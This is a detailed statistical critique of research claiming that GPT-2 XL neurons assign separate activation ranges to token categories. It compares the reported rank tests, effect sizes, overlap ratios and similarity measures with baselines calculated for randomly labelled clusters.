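| Restructuring | The step from all the xⱼ to every z in the next layer | Different weights can produce different categories | Whether the pieces that one neuron takes from several precursors resemble one another |

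### How much the correlations add

The three-factor paper reports rank correlations between a core-token's activation in the second layer and its measures of the three factors: 0.94 for priming, 0.999 for attention and 0.989 for phasing. It used the ten most strongly connected precursors of each neuron.

For the priming figure, the group averaged the precursors' activations over all the second-layer neurons at each rank from 1 to 100. Averaging over thousands of neurons removes most of the noise and can make a weak correlation look strong. If the correlation within each neuron were only 0.035, and the noise were independent across neurons, averaging 6,400 neurons would raise it to about 0.94. The paper's plot for a single neuron shows a weaker relationship. For phasing, the group also tested each neuron separately and reported a mean correlation of 0.976, which averaging across neurons can't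 explain.

A different problem is that the measure of attention depends on the same precursors as the measure of phasing. For each token, attention is the sum of the weights of the precursors that have that token among their core-tokens, and phasing is the number of those precursors. The weight between two neurons is the same for every token, so the sum can differ between tokens only because different precursors have them as core-tokens. Pichat and colleagues themselves suspect that the factors are highly correlated, and they call a regression that combines all three "illustrative only". Separately, the factors account for 74, 75 and 54 per cent of the variance, which adds up to more than 200 per cent, so they must overlap a great deal.

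Another result looks more like attention in the psychological sense. The more strongly a precursor is connected to the second-layer neuron, the wider the range of activations its shared tokens have in that neuron (a correlation of 0.988). The group compares this to psychological models in which attending to a dimension stretches it, making objects easier to tell apart. However, strongly connected precursors also share more tokens, and a larger sample tends to have a wider range. If activations were spread evenly over an interval, two tokens drawn at random would span a third of it on average, and five would span two thirds. Attributing any stretching to the weights would require comparing equal numbers of tokens.

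Two neurons can share many core-tokens without the later one getting them from the earlier one. Both can read the embedding of "knife" from the residual stream, where it is part of r. Ablating the first-layer neuron would show how much of the second neuron's response depends on it.

The evidence for clipping is also uneven. One of the four features the clipping paper lists is that only a small part of a precursor's core-tokens carries over, which would be true of almost any two neurons unless their lists were nearly the same. Another is that the tokens that carry over are more alike than the full list. This is a real empirical claim, because a random subset would on average be exactly as alike as the full list. The other two are that these tokens differ from the rest on certain embedding dimensions and that the two groups have different centres. Almost any division of a list produces some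 differences of this kind. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 dimensions, so testing each one at the 5 per cent level would produce about 80 differences by chance.

### What does not follow from the sum

The group sometimes presents an empirical claim as a consequence of the formula. In the 2024 paper on selectors, Pichat and colleagues explain why the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly might resemble one another, which they call categorical convergence. They argue that "by the mathematical construction" of the sum, a token can have a high activation only if it belongs to several precursor categories at once. Tokens that share these categories could then differ only slightly in meaning.

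The formula doesn't require a neuron's highest activations to come from several precursors. Suppose a second-layer neuron gives a weight of 1 to both the weapons neuron and the utensils neuron, and ignore r and the normalisation. If "knife" has an activation of 2 in each, its activation in the second-layer neuron is 4. If "grenade" has an activation of 5 in the weapons neuron and 0 in the utensils neuron, its activation is 5, so it ranks above "knife" although it belongs to only one category. Whether trained neurons get their highest activations mostly from several precursors or from one depends on the trained weights and the data, as does whether tokens at an intersection are alike.

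The same example suggests that clipping may not need activation ranges. Suppose "gun" has an activation of 2 in the weapons neuron, the same as "knife", and 0 in the utensils neuron. The second-layer neuron then returns 2 for "gun" and 4 for "knife", and the difference comes entirely from the utensils neuron. An ordinary combination of the two neurons therefore separates the words, and neither neuron has to reserve a range for kitchen weapons.

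The group's own work suggests that something like this happens. When it introduces intra-neuronal attention, the March 2025 study cites "activation dispersion", the restructuring paper's finding that the tokens a second-layer neuron takes from a first-layer neuron do not form a continuous segment of the first neuron's activations. The study notes that this "might appear paradoxical" given a mechanism based on activation segments. There is no paradox if other neurons help to select the tokens, but then the activation ranges inside a single neuron explain much less of the selection.

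### Predictions and possible refutations

The hypothesis predicts two things. If one sorts a neuron's core-tokens into categories without looking at their activations, each category should occupy its own activation range, with less overlap than chance would produce. If one first divides the activations into ranges, the tokens in each range should be more alike than random groups of the same size. Pichat and colleagues tested both predictions, calling the first approach "top-down" and the second "bottom-up".

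Testing the further prediction that later layers use the ranges would require activation patching, which the study does not include. Its abstract says that intra-neuronal attention enables the restructuring in the next layer, but the study measures only activations and token similarity within each neuron.

Heavy overlap between categories would count against the hypothesis, as would activation ranges whose tokens are no more alike than chance would predict. The study found heavy overlap, along with a slight rise in token similarity towards the highest activations. It concluded that the results were "compatible" with intra-neuronal attention, which it now described as a threshold above which a neuron's tokens are somewhat more uniform. Below the threshold, activation is only weakly related to category.

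This claim is considerably weaker than the original one. Separate activation ranges for several categories would let later layers tell those categories apart, whereas a more uniform group at the top of the range could appear in any neuron that responds strongly to one thing and loosely to many others. The narrower claim is closer to response selectivity than to activation-range selection. Since the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data, a fair test would use neurons that played no part in forming it, such as those in GPT-2 XL's 46 other MLP layers.

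The choice of similarity measure also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The study judges similarity mainly by the model's input embeddings, which the researchers concede one could call "biased, self-referential, and anthropomorphic". They suggest that each layer's vectors might reveal a stronger relationship. This is possible, since neurons may well use categories that the embeddings don't capture. But if the researchers can always attribute a negative result to the wrong similarity measure, no result counts against the hypothesis. They would need to choose the measure before looking at the activations.

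### The difference from transformer attention

An attention head weighs positions in the same text, but a neuron's core-tokens can come from different texts. "Knife" may come from one passage and "gun" from another, and they appear on the same list only because a researcher averaged the neuron's activations for each token and sorted the results. The model never compares the two, so giving more weight to one can't take weight from the other. An attention head's weights directly determine what the head outputs, whereas a token's place on the list has no effect on the model.

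### Publication and later work

The study of intra-neuronal attention appeared as a preprint on 17 March 2025. The repository arXiv does not require peer review, but the website of the Paris institute where several of the authors work calls it an "online journal" in its listing for the three-factor paper by Pichat and colleagues.

The papers on selectors, the three factors, clipping, restructuring and intra-neuronal attention all concern the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with results from another model or a new set of recordings.

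The group built on this idea in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025), which describes a neuron as a space whose dimensions come from the categories of its precursors. In their account, intra-neuronal attention locates the most uniform zone, where these categories intersect. They propose this as an alternative to superposition for explaining why some neurons respond to unrelated things.

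The same paper describes a study by Haider and colleagues (2025) of several language models on text-classification datasets. They found that such neurons encode different concepts in different activation ranges. The activations for each concept follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and overlap little with those for other concepts. This is much closer to the original hypothesis than anything Pichat's group found in GPT-2 XL.

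## Whether categories of token occupy separate activation ranges

Pichat and colleagues looked for separate activation ranges in two ways. They sorted each neuron's core-tokens into categories and compared the categories' average activations. They then counted how many tokens from any category fell within each category's range of activations. The differences in averages and the overlaps between ranges look large, but categories drawn at random also have different averages and overlapping ranges, so the size of each result means little without a comparison to random categories.

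### The data

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, recorded the activations and had GPT-4 describe each neuron from the five passages that activated it most. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology of AI*, considered this too narrow because a neuron may respond to many kinds of token that don't appear in its top five passages. They used the 100 core-tokens instead, but acknowledged the drawback that tokens with high average activations tend to be the ones that depend least on context.

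The March 2025 study selects core-tokens in the same way for all 12,800 neurons in the first two MLP layers (layers 0 and 1). GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the core-tokens are roughly the top 0.2 per cent of each neuron's list.

The study doesn't report how often each core-token occurred in the passages, and rare tokens can make a list like this by chance. Suppose a token's activation varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the token occurs 100 times, its average will almost certainly lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If it occurs once, its average is a single activation, which has about a one-in-nine chance of exceeding 1.7 (assuming a bell-shaped distribution). Core-tokens in layer 0 have averages of about 1.8, so some of them may be rare tokens that happened to appear in a favourable context. This noise would blur real ranges, so the results could understate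 the support for the hypothesis.

### Sorting the tokens into five clusters

For the first test, Pichat and colleagues divided each neuron's 100 core-tokens into five clusters without using the activations. They did this in two ways: by hierarchical clustering of the GPT-2 XL embeddings with Ward's method, which keeps the spread within clusters small, and by prompting a model of the GPT-4 family to group the tokens.

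The number of clusters was fixed at five in advance. A neuron that responds to months and cities, each in its own range, would still have five clusters, perhaps two of months and three of cities. The two month clusters would overlap because they belong to the same category, but the lowest and highest clusters would be far apart. Overlap between neighbouring clusters therefore doesn't rule out separate ranges. A small gap between the lowest and highest clusters is harder to reconcile with them.

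It is also unclear how well the GPT-made clusters match what the neurons respond to. In the OpenAI project, a second copy of GPT-4 predicted each neuron's activations from the written description alone. Pichat and colleagues report that the average score was 0.15 and that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the studied model scored above 0.8. If GPT-4 describes most neurons poorly, its groupings of their tokens may not match the categories that model uses.

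### The rank test

To compare the clusters, Pichat and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which works on ranks and so doesn't require bell-shaped data. The token with the lowest activation gets rank 1 and the one with the highest gets rank 100. The test statistic is

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) · Σ nᵢ(r̄ᵢ − (N + 1)/2)²

where N is the number of tokens, nᵢ is the number in cluster i, and r̄ᵢ is the average rank in that cluster. With 100 tokens, the overall average rank is 50.5, and H measures how far the clusters' averages stray from it. If clusters and activations are unrelated, H exceeds 9.49 for about 5 per cent of neurons.

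If five clusters of 20 tokens have average ranks of 40, 46, 50, 55 and 61.5, H is 6.5, which is not significant. H rises to 10.9, which is significant, if the averages are 37, 45, 50, 55 and 65.5. Shifting some of the average ranks by a few places can therefore change whether the clusters pass the test.

The test is unreliable for small groups, so the researchers kept only neurons whose five clusters each held at least six tokens. This removed about two thirds of the neurons. For example, a neuron with 95 weapons and five kitchen utensils among its core-tokens would probably be removed, even if the utensils had the five highest activations. The study's conclusion is about tokens with the very highest activations, so the filter may have excluded some of the neurons that would have shown the effect best.

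| Clusters | Layer | Neurons tested | Significant difference among the five | Significant difference between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From embeddings | 0 | 2,194 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| From embeddings | 1 | 2,192 | 31.4% | 22.1% |
| From a GPT-4-family model | 0 | 2,316 | 18.4% | 12.0% |
| From a GPT-4-family model | 1 | 1,942 | 29.9% | 23.1% |

(The percentages in the first row fit 2,190 neurons rather than 2,194, a slip that changes nothing of substance.)

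These shares are well above 5 per cent, so category and activation are related in some neurons. If 5 per cent of unrelated neurons pass the test and all related ones do, related neurons make up between 14 and 28 per cent of those tested, depending on the row. The true share would be higher if the test misses some related neurons. Still, most neurons showed no significant difference, and Pichat and colleagues call the relationship "tenuous" in their abstract.

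A neuron can pass the test even when the relationship is weak. With 100 tokens and no ties, H divided by 99 is the share of the variation in ranks that lies between clusters, so the threshold of 9.49 corresponds to 9.6 per cent. A neuron with a "significant" difference can therefore have over 90 per cent of the variation inside its clusters, which is very far from five separate ranges.

The last column of the table uses a stricter threshold. Five clusters make ten pairs, so the researchers divided the 5 per cent level by 20 to correct for the number of comparisons. If the clusters were random, those with the lowest and highest averages should then differ significantly in no more than about 5 per cent of neurons, even though the researchers picked those two after seeing the averages. The observed 12 to 23 per cent is again more than chance.

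Pichat and colleagues suggest that these percentages are low because the clusters contain few tokens. Small clusters do make the corrected threshold harder to pass. With 20 tokens in each cluster, the two average ranks must differ by about 26 places. But small clusters also have noisier averages, which widens the gap between the lowest and highest.

### Two reasons to doubt the 5 per cent

The Kruskal-Wallis test treats the 100 tokens as independent observations, but GPT-2 XL has separate tokens for many words with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. These variants tend to have similar embeddings, so they will often be in the same cluster, and a neuron will often respond to them similarly.

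If every core-token were paired with another that had the same activation and was in the same cluster, and the clusters were otherwise random, the test would count 50 observations as 100. H would roughly double, and about 32 per cent of neurons would pass. If only half the tokens were paired, about 18 per cent would pass. These figures are calculated for this example and do not come from the study, but they happen to span almost the same range as the reported shares.

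The actual effect is presumably smaller, because real spelling variants don't have identical activations and not every list will be full of them. Rerunning the test with only one token from each group of variants would be an easy way to check, since a neuron that responds equally to "knife" and "Knife" hasn't separated two categories.

Another problem is that clusters made from embeddings should differ somewhat in activation even in an untrained layer-0 neuron with random weights, because nearly identical embeddings contribute nearly the same amount to the neuron's weighted sum, whatever its weights are.

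So 5 per cent is the right comparison for the claim that category and activation are unrelated (leaving the twins aside), but few people would expect them to be. Neurons with random weights are the better comparison for the claim that training has given neurons separate ranges for separate categories. The size of the effect in such neurons is hard to guess, because picking each neuron's 100 most activating tokens narrows the differences between them.

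### How large a gap sorting creates

Pichat and colleagues ranked each neuron's clusters by average activation, from K1 (lowest) to K5 (highest). They measured the gaps between clusters with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The average d between K1 and K5 was 0.82 in layer 0 and 1.00 in layer 1 for embedding clusters, and 0.90 and 1.09 for GPT-made clusters.

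A d of 0.8 is large by the usual rule of thumb, and the researchers describe these effects as strong or extremely high. But K5 is above K1 by definition. Dividing 100 numbers into five groups at random and sorting the groups by their averages would also produce a gap between the first and the last.

The study gives no figure for that gap, but it is easy to derive. The average of 20 randomly chosen tokens has a standard error of 1/√20 = 0.224 standard deviations. The largest and smallest of five independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average. Multiplying the two gives

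2.33 / √20 = 0.52

Random clusters of 20 therefore produce a d of about 0.52 between K1 and K5. The observed values are 1.6 to 2.1 times as large.

By the same reasoning, if the five clusters were random groups, their averages would tend to bunch in the middle, so the gaps between neighbouring clusters should be larger at the two ends than in between. At the other extreme, if the clusters occupied five adjoining ranges of equal width, with the tokens spread evenly inside each, neighbouring clusters would have a d of √12, or about 3.46.

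| Cohen's d between | Random clusters of 20 (calculated) | Embeddings, layer 0 | Embeddings, layer 1 | GPT-made, layer 0 | GPT-made, layer 1 | Five separate ranges (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 and K2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3.46 |
| K2 and K3 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.46 |
| K3 and K4 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3.46 |
| K4 and K5 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 3.46 |
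| K1 and K5 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 13.86 |

The observed values follow much the same pattern as the random ones but are higher throughout, with the largest gaps at the ends. They are far from the values that separate ranges would produce.

If the clusters are bell-shaped, d can be converted into the probability that a random token from K5 has a higher activation than a random token from K1. That probability is about 72 per cent when d is 0.82 and 78 per cent when d is 1.09, compared with 64 per cent under random labels, where d is 0.52. It would be 100 per cent if the ranges were separate. For neighbouring clusters, the observed values of d correspond to about 55 to 60 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.

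The random value of 0.52 assumes clusters of equal size, and it is close to the minimum. Small clusters have noisier averages, so they more often have the highest or lowest average, which widens the gap. For clusters of 6, 10, 16, 28 and 40 tokens, which would pass the study's filter, the expected gap is about 0.65. The study doesn't report cluster sizes, but if they were typically this uneven, the layer-0 effect with embedding clusters would be only a quarter larger than chance.

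### The larger gap at the top

Pichat and colleagues attach some importance to the fact that average activation rises more between the two highest clusters than between the two lowest. In layer 0, with embedding clusters, it rises by 0.05 from K1 to K2 and by 0.10 from K4 to K5. In the other three comparisons, the gap between K4 and K5 is 1.6 to 2.0 times the gap between K1 and K2. The researchers conclude that activation hardly distinguishes the lower clusters from one another but somewhat distinguishes the highest one.

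A skewed distribution can produce the same pattern. The core-tokens are the top of a long sorted list, and such lists usually have many values just above the cut-off and a few far above it. Whichever cluster happens to contain those few high values gets a much higher average and becomes K5. No cluster gets a correspondingly low average, because the cut-off prevents any core-token from lying far below the rest.

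To estimate this effect roughly, suppose the 100 activations follow an exponential distribution above the cut-off. Five random clusters of 20 would have an average gap of about 0.17 standard deviations at the top and 0.13 at the bottom, a ratio of 1.3. That accounts for only some of the observed asymmetry. Stronger skew or uneven clusters would account for more.

Cohen's d is a partial check, because it divides each gap by the spread of the clusters involved. With embedding clusters, the top gap on this measure is 16 per cent larger than the bottom one in layer 0 and 28 per cent larger in layer 1. With GPT-made clusters, it is 6 per cent smaller in layer 0 and 4 per cent larger in layer 1. So the asymmetry largely disappears in half of the comparisons, and the clusters at the top seem to be farther apart mainly because their activations are more spread out. Dividing the average raw gaps by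 the average d suggests that the spread is about 1.6 to 1.7 times as large at the top as at the bottom, although a ratio of averages is only a rough guide.

The researchers also note that the effects are stronger in layer 1 than in layer 0, and raise the possibility that the phenomenon increases with depth. Both ways of making clusters show this difference, but they use the same activations, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of a trend. The comparison also covers only two of 48 layers.

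### The overlap test

Clusters with different average activations can still have overlapping ranges, so Pichat and colleagues also measured overlap. For each GPT-made cluster, they found the lowest and highest activation among its tokens and counted the core-tokens from any cluster that fell within that range. They then divided this count by the number of tokens in the cluster, so a cluster gets a ratio of 1 if no other cluster's core-tokens fall within its range.

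The averages ranged from 4.87 to 5.11 for the five clusters in layer 0, and from 4.55 to 4.70 in layer 1. A typical cluster's range therefore contained about 4.5 to 5 times as many tokens as the cluster itself. The researchers describe this as strong interleaving, and it shows that the clusters do not occupy separate ranges.

An earlier example from Pichat and colleagues shows interleaved tokens in a layer-1 neuron. "Library" has an average activation of 2.09, and the next tokens are "kinderg" (the start of "kindergarten") at 2.11 and then "menu". They chose this case because the neighbours are so unlike each other, so it isn't typical.

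It is less obvious whether a ratio of 4.6 or 5.1 is high or low, and again the study has no chance baseline. It can be worked out by counting gaps. Line up N tokens in order of activation, and give a random m of them the label of one cluster. These m tokens divide the remaining N − m into m + 1 groups: one below the lowest labelled token, one above the highest, and m − 1 in between. By symmetry, each group has an average size of (N − m)/(m + 1). The range therefore contains the m labelled tokens and, on average, (m − 1)(N − m)/(m + 1) others. Adding these up and dividing by m gives the expected ratio, which simplifies to

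[(m − 1)(N + 1)/(m + 1) + 1] / m

For m = 20 and N = 100, the range contains 92.4 tokens and the ratio is 4.62. The average ratio over all five clusters was 4.99 in layer 0 and 4.63 in layer 1, so by this measure the clusters overlapped about as much as randomly labeled clusters would.

Cluster size also complicates this comparison. The expected ratio is 12.2 for a cluster of six tokens and 2.4 for a cluster of 40. Because the expected ratio rises so steeply for small clusters, any unevenness in cluster size raises the average over the five clusters.

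| Sizes of the five clusters | Average ratio under random labels (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 4.62 |
| 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 4.95 |
| 6, 10, 16, 28, 40 | 6.40 |

Moderately uneven clusters with random labels would match the layer-0 result almost exactly. The layer-1 result would then be slightly below chance, which would fit the somewhat larger differences in average activation in that layer. If the sizes were very uneven, both layers would show less overlap than chance. Only the actual sizes could settle this. (The model sometimes left a few tokens out of its clusters, which lowers N, but this has little effect. With N = 90 and five clusters of 18, the ratio is 4.58.)

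Another weakness of the measure is that it uses only the lowest and highest activation in each cluster, so one stray token can hide an otherwise clear separation. If 19 of a cluster's 20 tokens had the 19 highest activations and the last had the lowest of all, the range would contain all 100 tokens and the ratio would be 5, which is worse than the value for random labels. Yet an activation above a certain level would still be a nearly perfect sign of that category. The overlap result therefore rules out cleanly separated ranges but is poor evidence against partly separated ones. Ignoring the two highest and two lowest tokens in each cluster would make the measure much less sensitive to stray tokens.

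### What the chi-squared test rejects

Pichat and colleagues found the overlap statistically significant for at least 99.6 per cent of neurons at every cluster position. The percentages are this high because of the choice of null hypothesis, so they are not strong evidence of anything unusual.

A chi-squared test compares observed counts with the counts one would expect if the null hypothesis were true. Here the observed count is n, the number of tokens inside the cluster's range, and the expected count is m, the number in the cluster. The two are equal only if the range contains no tokens from other clusters. The null hypothesis is therefore perfect separation, and the statistic is

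χ² = (n − m)²/m + (n − m)²/(N − m)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. For a cluster of 20 in a set of 100, eight outsiders in the range give a value of 4, which is enough. Random labels put about 72 outsiders in the range, which gives a value of about 327. Almost every neuron would pass this test whether its categories were unrelated or moderately related to its activations.

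The result rules out one version of the hypothesis, in which each category has its own range, but it can't distinguish weak separation from none. The researchers say that the overlap doesn't contradict the differences in average activation. They note that the tokens from other clusters in K5's range might come mostly from K4, which would fit a gradual ordering of the clusters, or equally from all the other clusters, which would not. Their ratio doesn't record which clusters these tokens belong to.

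### Shuffled labels and random weights

A permutation test would replace most of these approximations with a direct comparison. For each neuron, the test keeps the 100 activations and the five cluster sizes fixed and shuffles the cluster labels among the tokens. It then sorts the shuffled clusters by average activation, as in the study, and calculates the gap between K1 and K5, the gaps between neighbours, and the overlap ratio. Repeating this 999 times shows how large each value tends to be when labels and activations are unrelated. If 12 of the 999 shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013.

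Testing against shuffled data accounts for the sorting, the uneven clusters and the skewed activations, because the shuffled data have all three. The test also doesn't need the six-token filter, so it could include all 12,800 neurons. The computation is small by current standards, and OpenAI has published the activations. The test needs each neuron's labels and activations, so the averages in the study's tables are not enough.

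Ordinary shuffling would still separate "knife" from "Knife", treating them as independent. Moving each group of spelling variants as a block could avoid this. Shuffling also can't show whether training is responsible for a relationship, because a random weighted sum of embeddings would have one too. Testing that would require giving the neurons random weights, running the same passages through them, picking new core-tokens and repeating the analysis. If, say, 20 per cent of random neurons also showed significant differences, the 21.5 per cent in layer 0 would be almost no evidence about what neurons learn.

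The same comparisons would be useful for more favourable results, such as the largely separate ranges that Haider and colleagues reported in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They studied neurons that are highly salient for particular concepts, whereas Pichat's group took every neuron that passed the filter for cluster size. Choosing salient neurons makes separation more likely, which is reasonable if the aim is to find neurons where ranges are useful. Both findings can be correct, because some selected neurons may have clear ranges while a typical neuron from the first two layers of GPT-2 XL shows little sign of them. To compare the findings properly, one would choose the salient neurons on one set of texts, measure the overlap between ranges on another, and compare it with the overlap for shuffled concept labels.

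## Whether the strongest activations pick out similar tokens

When Pichat and colleagues sorted core-tokens into categories, the categories differed only slightly in activation. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, sorting each neuron's 100 core-tokens by average activation, dividing them into four groups, and measuring how alike the tokens in each group were. If the categories had separate activation ranges, the tokens in each group should be more alike than tokens grouped at random.

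Similarity within a group of tokens was measured as the mean cosine similarity between the GPT-2 XL embeddings of every pair. One grouping used quartiles of 25 tokens each. The other used hierarchical clustering of the activations, which puts boundaries at gaps and lets the groups differ in size. Neither grouping required a minimum group size, so both cover all 6,400 neurons in each layer.

| Groups | Layer | Lowest activations | Second | Third | Highest activations | Third quartile of all pairs (calculated) |
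|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | 0 | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.364 | 0.393 | 0.475 |
| Quartiles | 1 | 0.375 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.426 | 0.499 |
| Clusters | 0 | 0.389 | 0.432 | 0.449 | 0.467 | 0.475 |
| Clusters | 1 | 0.444 | 0.477 | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.499 |

Similarity rises at every step in all four rows. With so many neurons, chance variation in the quartile averages should be around 0.001 or less, so the rise is real, but it is small. In *Neuropsychology of AI*, Pichat and colleagues found that the similarities of neighbouring core-tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.16 within a neuron. The difference between the lowest and highest quartiles is about 0.3 of that standard deviation. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair from the highest quartile is more alike than a random pair from the lowest about 58 or 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

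The averages also don't show how common the effect is. A rise of 0.045 in every neuron would give the same average as a rise of 0.45 in a tenth of them and none in the rest. The study calls the effect systematic, but it doesn't report how many neurons have it.

### A standard that random groups also fail

Pichat and colleagues compared each quartile group's mean similarity with the third quartile of similarity across all 4,950 pairs of core-tokens, the value that a quarter of the pairs exceed. Each group's mean fell below this value in at least 96.7 per cent of neurons, and the means of the three lower groups did so in over 99.9 per cent. The researchers concluded that the groups are not very uniform.

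However, a quarter of *individual pairs* exceed the third quartile, while a group's mean averages 300 pairs. A random group's mean is therefore close to the mean of all pairs, which is normally well below the third quartile.

The study doesn't report the mean of all pairs, but the earlier paper allows a rough estimate. Among core-tokens next to each other in order of activation, the mean similarity was 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1, about 0.1 below the third quartiles of 0.48 and 0.51. If the same gap holds for all pairs, their mean is about 0.37 in layer 0 and 0.40 in layer 1.

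The means of random groups of 25 would scatter around those values. Since the standard deviation between pairs is 0.16, the standard deviation of the group means can't be more than about 0.04. The third quartile is therefore at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average random group, and over 99 per cent of random groups would fail. The top quartile fails in 97.6 per cent of layer-0 neurons and 96.7 per cent of layer-1 neurons, so it passes more often than a random group would.

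Even a neuron with perfectly separate ranges could fail the test. Suppose its core-tokens are 50 months and 50 cities, and every city has a higher activation than every month, so each quartile group contains only months or only cities. Pairs from the same category make up 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs, nearly half, so the third quartile falls near the middle of the same-category similarities. A group of only cities would therefore have roughly an even chance of passing.

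The researchers then tested whether the share of neurons below the third quartile differed from one half, but random groups would not produce one half either. The p-values for the clustered groups also match a test on 100 observations instead of 6,400, as if the calculation had used percentages instead of counts. For the third cluster in layer 0, where 59.5 per cent of neurons fall below the third quartile, the reported p-value is 0.058, but with 6,400 neurons it would be practically zero. This error matters little because one half was the wrong value to test against.

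The mean of all pairs is a more useful comparison. The four quartile groups have an average similarity of 0.365 in layer 0 and 0.395 in layer 1, almost exactly the estimates for all pairs. The top group is slightly more uniform than a random group and the bottom group slightly less, but overall the sorting barely brings similar tokens together. Neighbouring tokens have similarities of 0.38 and 0.42, perhaps 0.01 or 0.02 above average. If categories had their own activation ranges, neighbours would nearly always belong to the same category, and the difference should be much larger.

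### A threshold or a gradual rise

Pichat and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold effect, which they call "attentional dichotomization". The similarities do rise most between the third and fourth quartiles, by 0.029 in layer 0 and 0.031 in layer 1.

But activation probably rises most there too, since the core-tokens' activations are likely to be skewed. The exponential approximation used for the category clusters also gives a rough idea of how far apart the quartiles' activations are here.

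| | First to second quartile | Second to third | Third to fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average activation, in standard deviations (calculated) | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1.39 |
| Rise in similarity, layer 0 | 0.0053 | 0.0106 | 0.0289 |
| Rise per standard deviation, layer 0 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Rise in similarity, layer 1 | 0.0076 | 0.0127 | 0.0305 |
| Rise per standard deviation, layer 1 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

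On this assumption, similarity increases by about 0.02 for each standard deviation of activation, at both the bottom and the top of the list. A gradual rise fits the averages about as well as a threshold does. Individual neurons might still have thresholds at different levels, since averaging them would produce a gradual rise. Settling this would require plots for single neurons.

### Other reasons for the top tokens to be alike

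Spelling variants such as "knife" and "Knife", which may have inflated the results of the rank test, could also account for part of the rise in similarity. Each pair of variants with a similarity of 0.8, instead of the usual 0.37, raises the mean of a 25-token group by 0.0014. A similarity of 0.8 is realistic because the most similar neighbours on a neuron's list average 0.82 in layer 0. Twelve separate pairs would raise the mean by only 0.017, less than half the difference between the lowest and highest quartiles. Larger families of variants have more effect, because eight variants of one word make 28 pairs and raise the mean by 0.04. Variants could therefore explain the whole rise only if large families were common in the highest quartile and rare in the lowest.

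The similarity may also come from how a neuron computes its activation. Its weighted sum is largest for embeddings that point in the direction of its weights, and such embeddings resemble one another. If c is the cosine between a token's embedding and the weight vector, the part of two embeddings that lies along the weights contributes c₁ × c₂ to their similarity. If c is 0.30 for tokens in the lowest quartile and 0.37 for those in the highest, the contribution rises from 0.09 to 0.137. That increase of 0.047 is slightly more than the entire rise in layer 0.

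Those two cosines are invented, but the effect should occur in any neuron whose input is mainly the token's own embedding, even one with random weights, though it would probably be weaker there. Pichat and colleagues measured similarity in the same embeddings that feed into layer 0, so the test is partly circular for that layer. This argument applies less directly to layer 1, where the rise is slightly larger, so it can't fully explain the rise.

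A different set of embeddings would make the test less circular. *Neuropsychology of AI* compared GPT-2 XL's embeddings with those of three other models. The other models' embeddings gave neighbouring core-tokens in layer 0 higher similarities, averaging between 0.53 and 0.57, with about half the spread. The researchers preferred GPT-2 XL's embeddings because they distinguish better between tokens and match the model's vocabulary. The 2025 study used only GPT-2 XL's embeddings for its similarity test, so we don't know whether the rise would appear with the others.

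Closeness in activation can't explain the clustered groups' high similarities. All four groups have a mean similarity above 0.44 in layer 1, but neighbouring core-tokens in that layer, which are as close in activation as tokens can be, average only 0.42.

Small clusters might seem more uniform than large ones, depending on how similarity was calculated. Group size makes no difference on average if the calculation compares only different tokens. If it also compares each token with itself, every group gains some similarities of exactly 1, and these make up a larger share of the comparisons in a small group. With a true similarity of 0.37, the result would be 0.395 for 25 tokens, 0.433 for 10, 0.496 for five and 1 for a single token. The study doesn't specify whether it included self-comparisons, how it treated single-token clusters or how large the clusters were. High activations tend to be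 widely spaced, so the top clusters are probably the smallest, and self-comparisons alone could make similarity rise steadily with activation. The quartile groups all have 25 tokens, so their smaller rise is safer to rely on.

### When the context does the work

All of these tests use a token's average activation, which hides differences between contexts. This matters even in the first layers, where many neurons respond to the surrounding text as well as the current token. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, reports hundreds of such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the same family as GPT-2 XL.

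One of them, neuron 704, activates on Commonwealth English. Words such as "UK", "favour", "Labour" and "whilst" earlier in the text raise its weighted sum, and words such as "color", "Texas" and "gotten" lower it. Gibson identified the neuron from the model's weights, with the help of one sample text on which it did not activate.

His method starts from the attention heads, which have to bring information about earlier words to the neuron's position. In the first layer, each position's vector is just a token embedding plus a position embedding. This lets him split a head's attention weights, approximately, into a part for position and a part for content:

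weight on token i = posᵢ · contentᵢ / Σ posⱼ · contentⱼ

Here posᵢ is the weight the head would give to position i if all the tokens were the same, and contentᵢ depends on the token at that position and on the current token. Normalisation complicates this split, but reconstructing the attention pattern typically moves only about 5 per cent of the weight to different positions.

The denominator makes tokens compete. But some heads spread their attention widely and respond only weakly to content. Their denominator is an average over many tokens, so it changes little between texts of the same kind. Gibson shows that the denominator's variance depends on the sum of the squared position weights. That sum is 0.002 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens and 0.2 for one that covers only five, so the wide head's denominator fluctuates a tenth as much.

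Gibson chose six heads with wide attention and treated their denominators as constants, which he took from a "calibration text" with a typical proportion of common words like "the". The total that these heads contribute to a neuron's weighted sum then becomes

Σ posᵢ · contribution(xᵢ)

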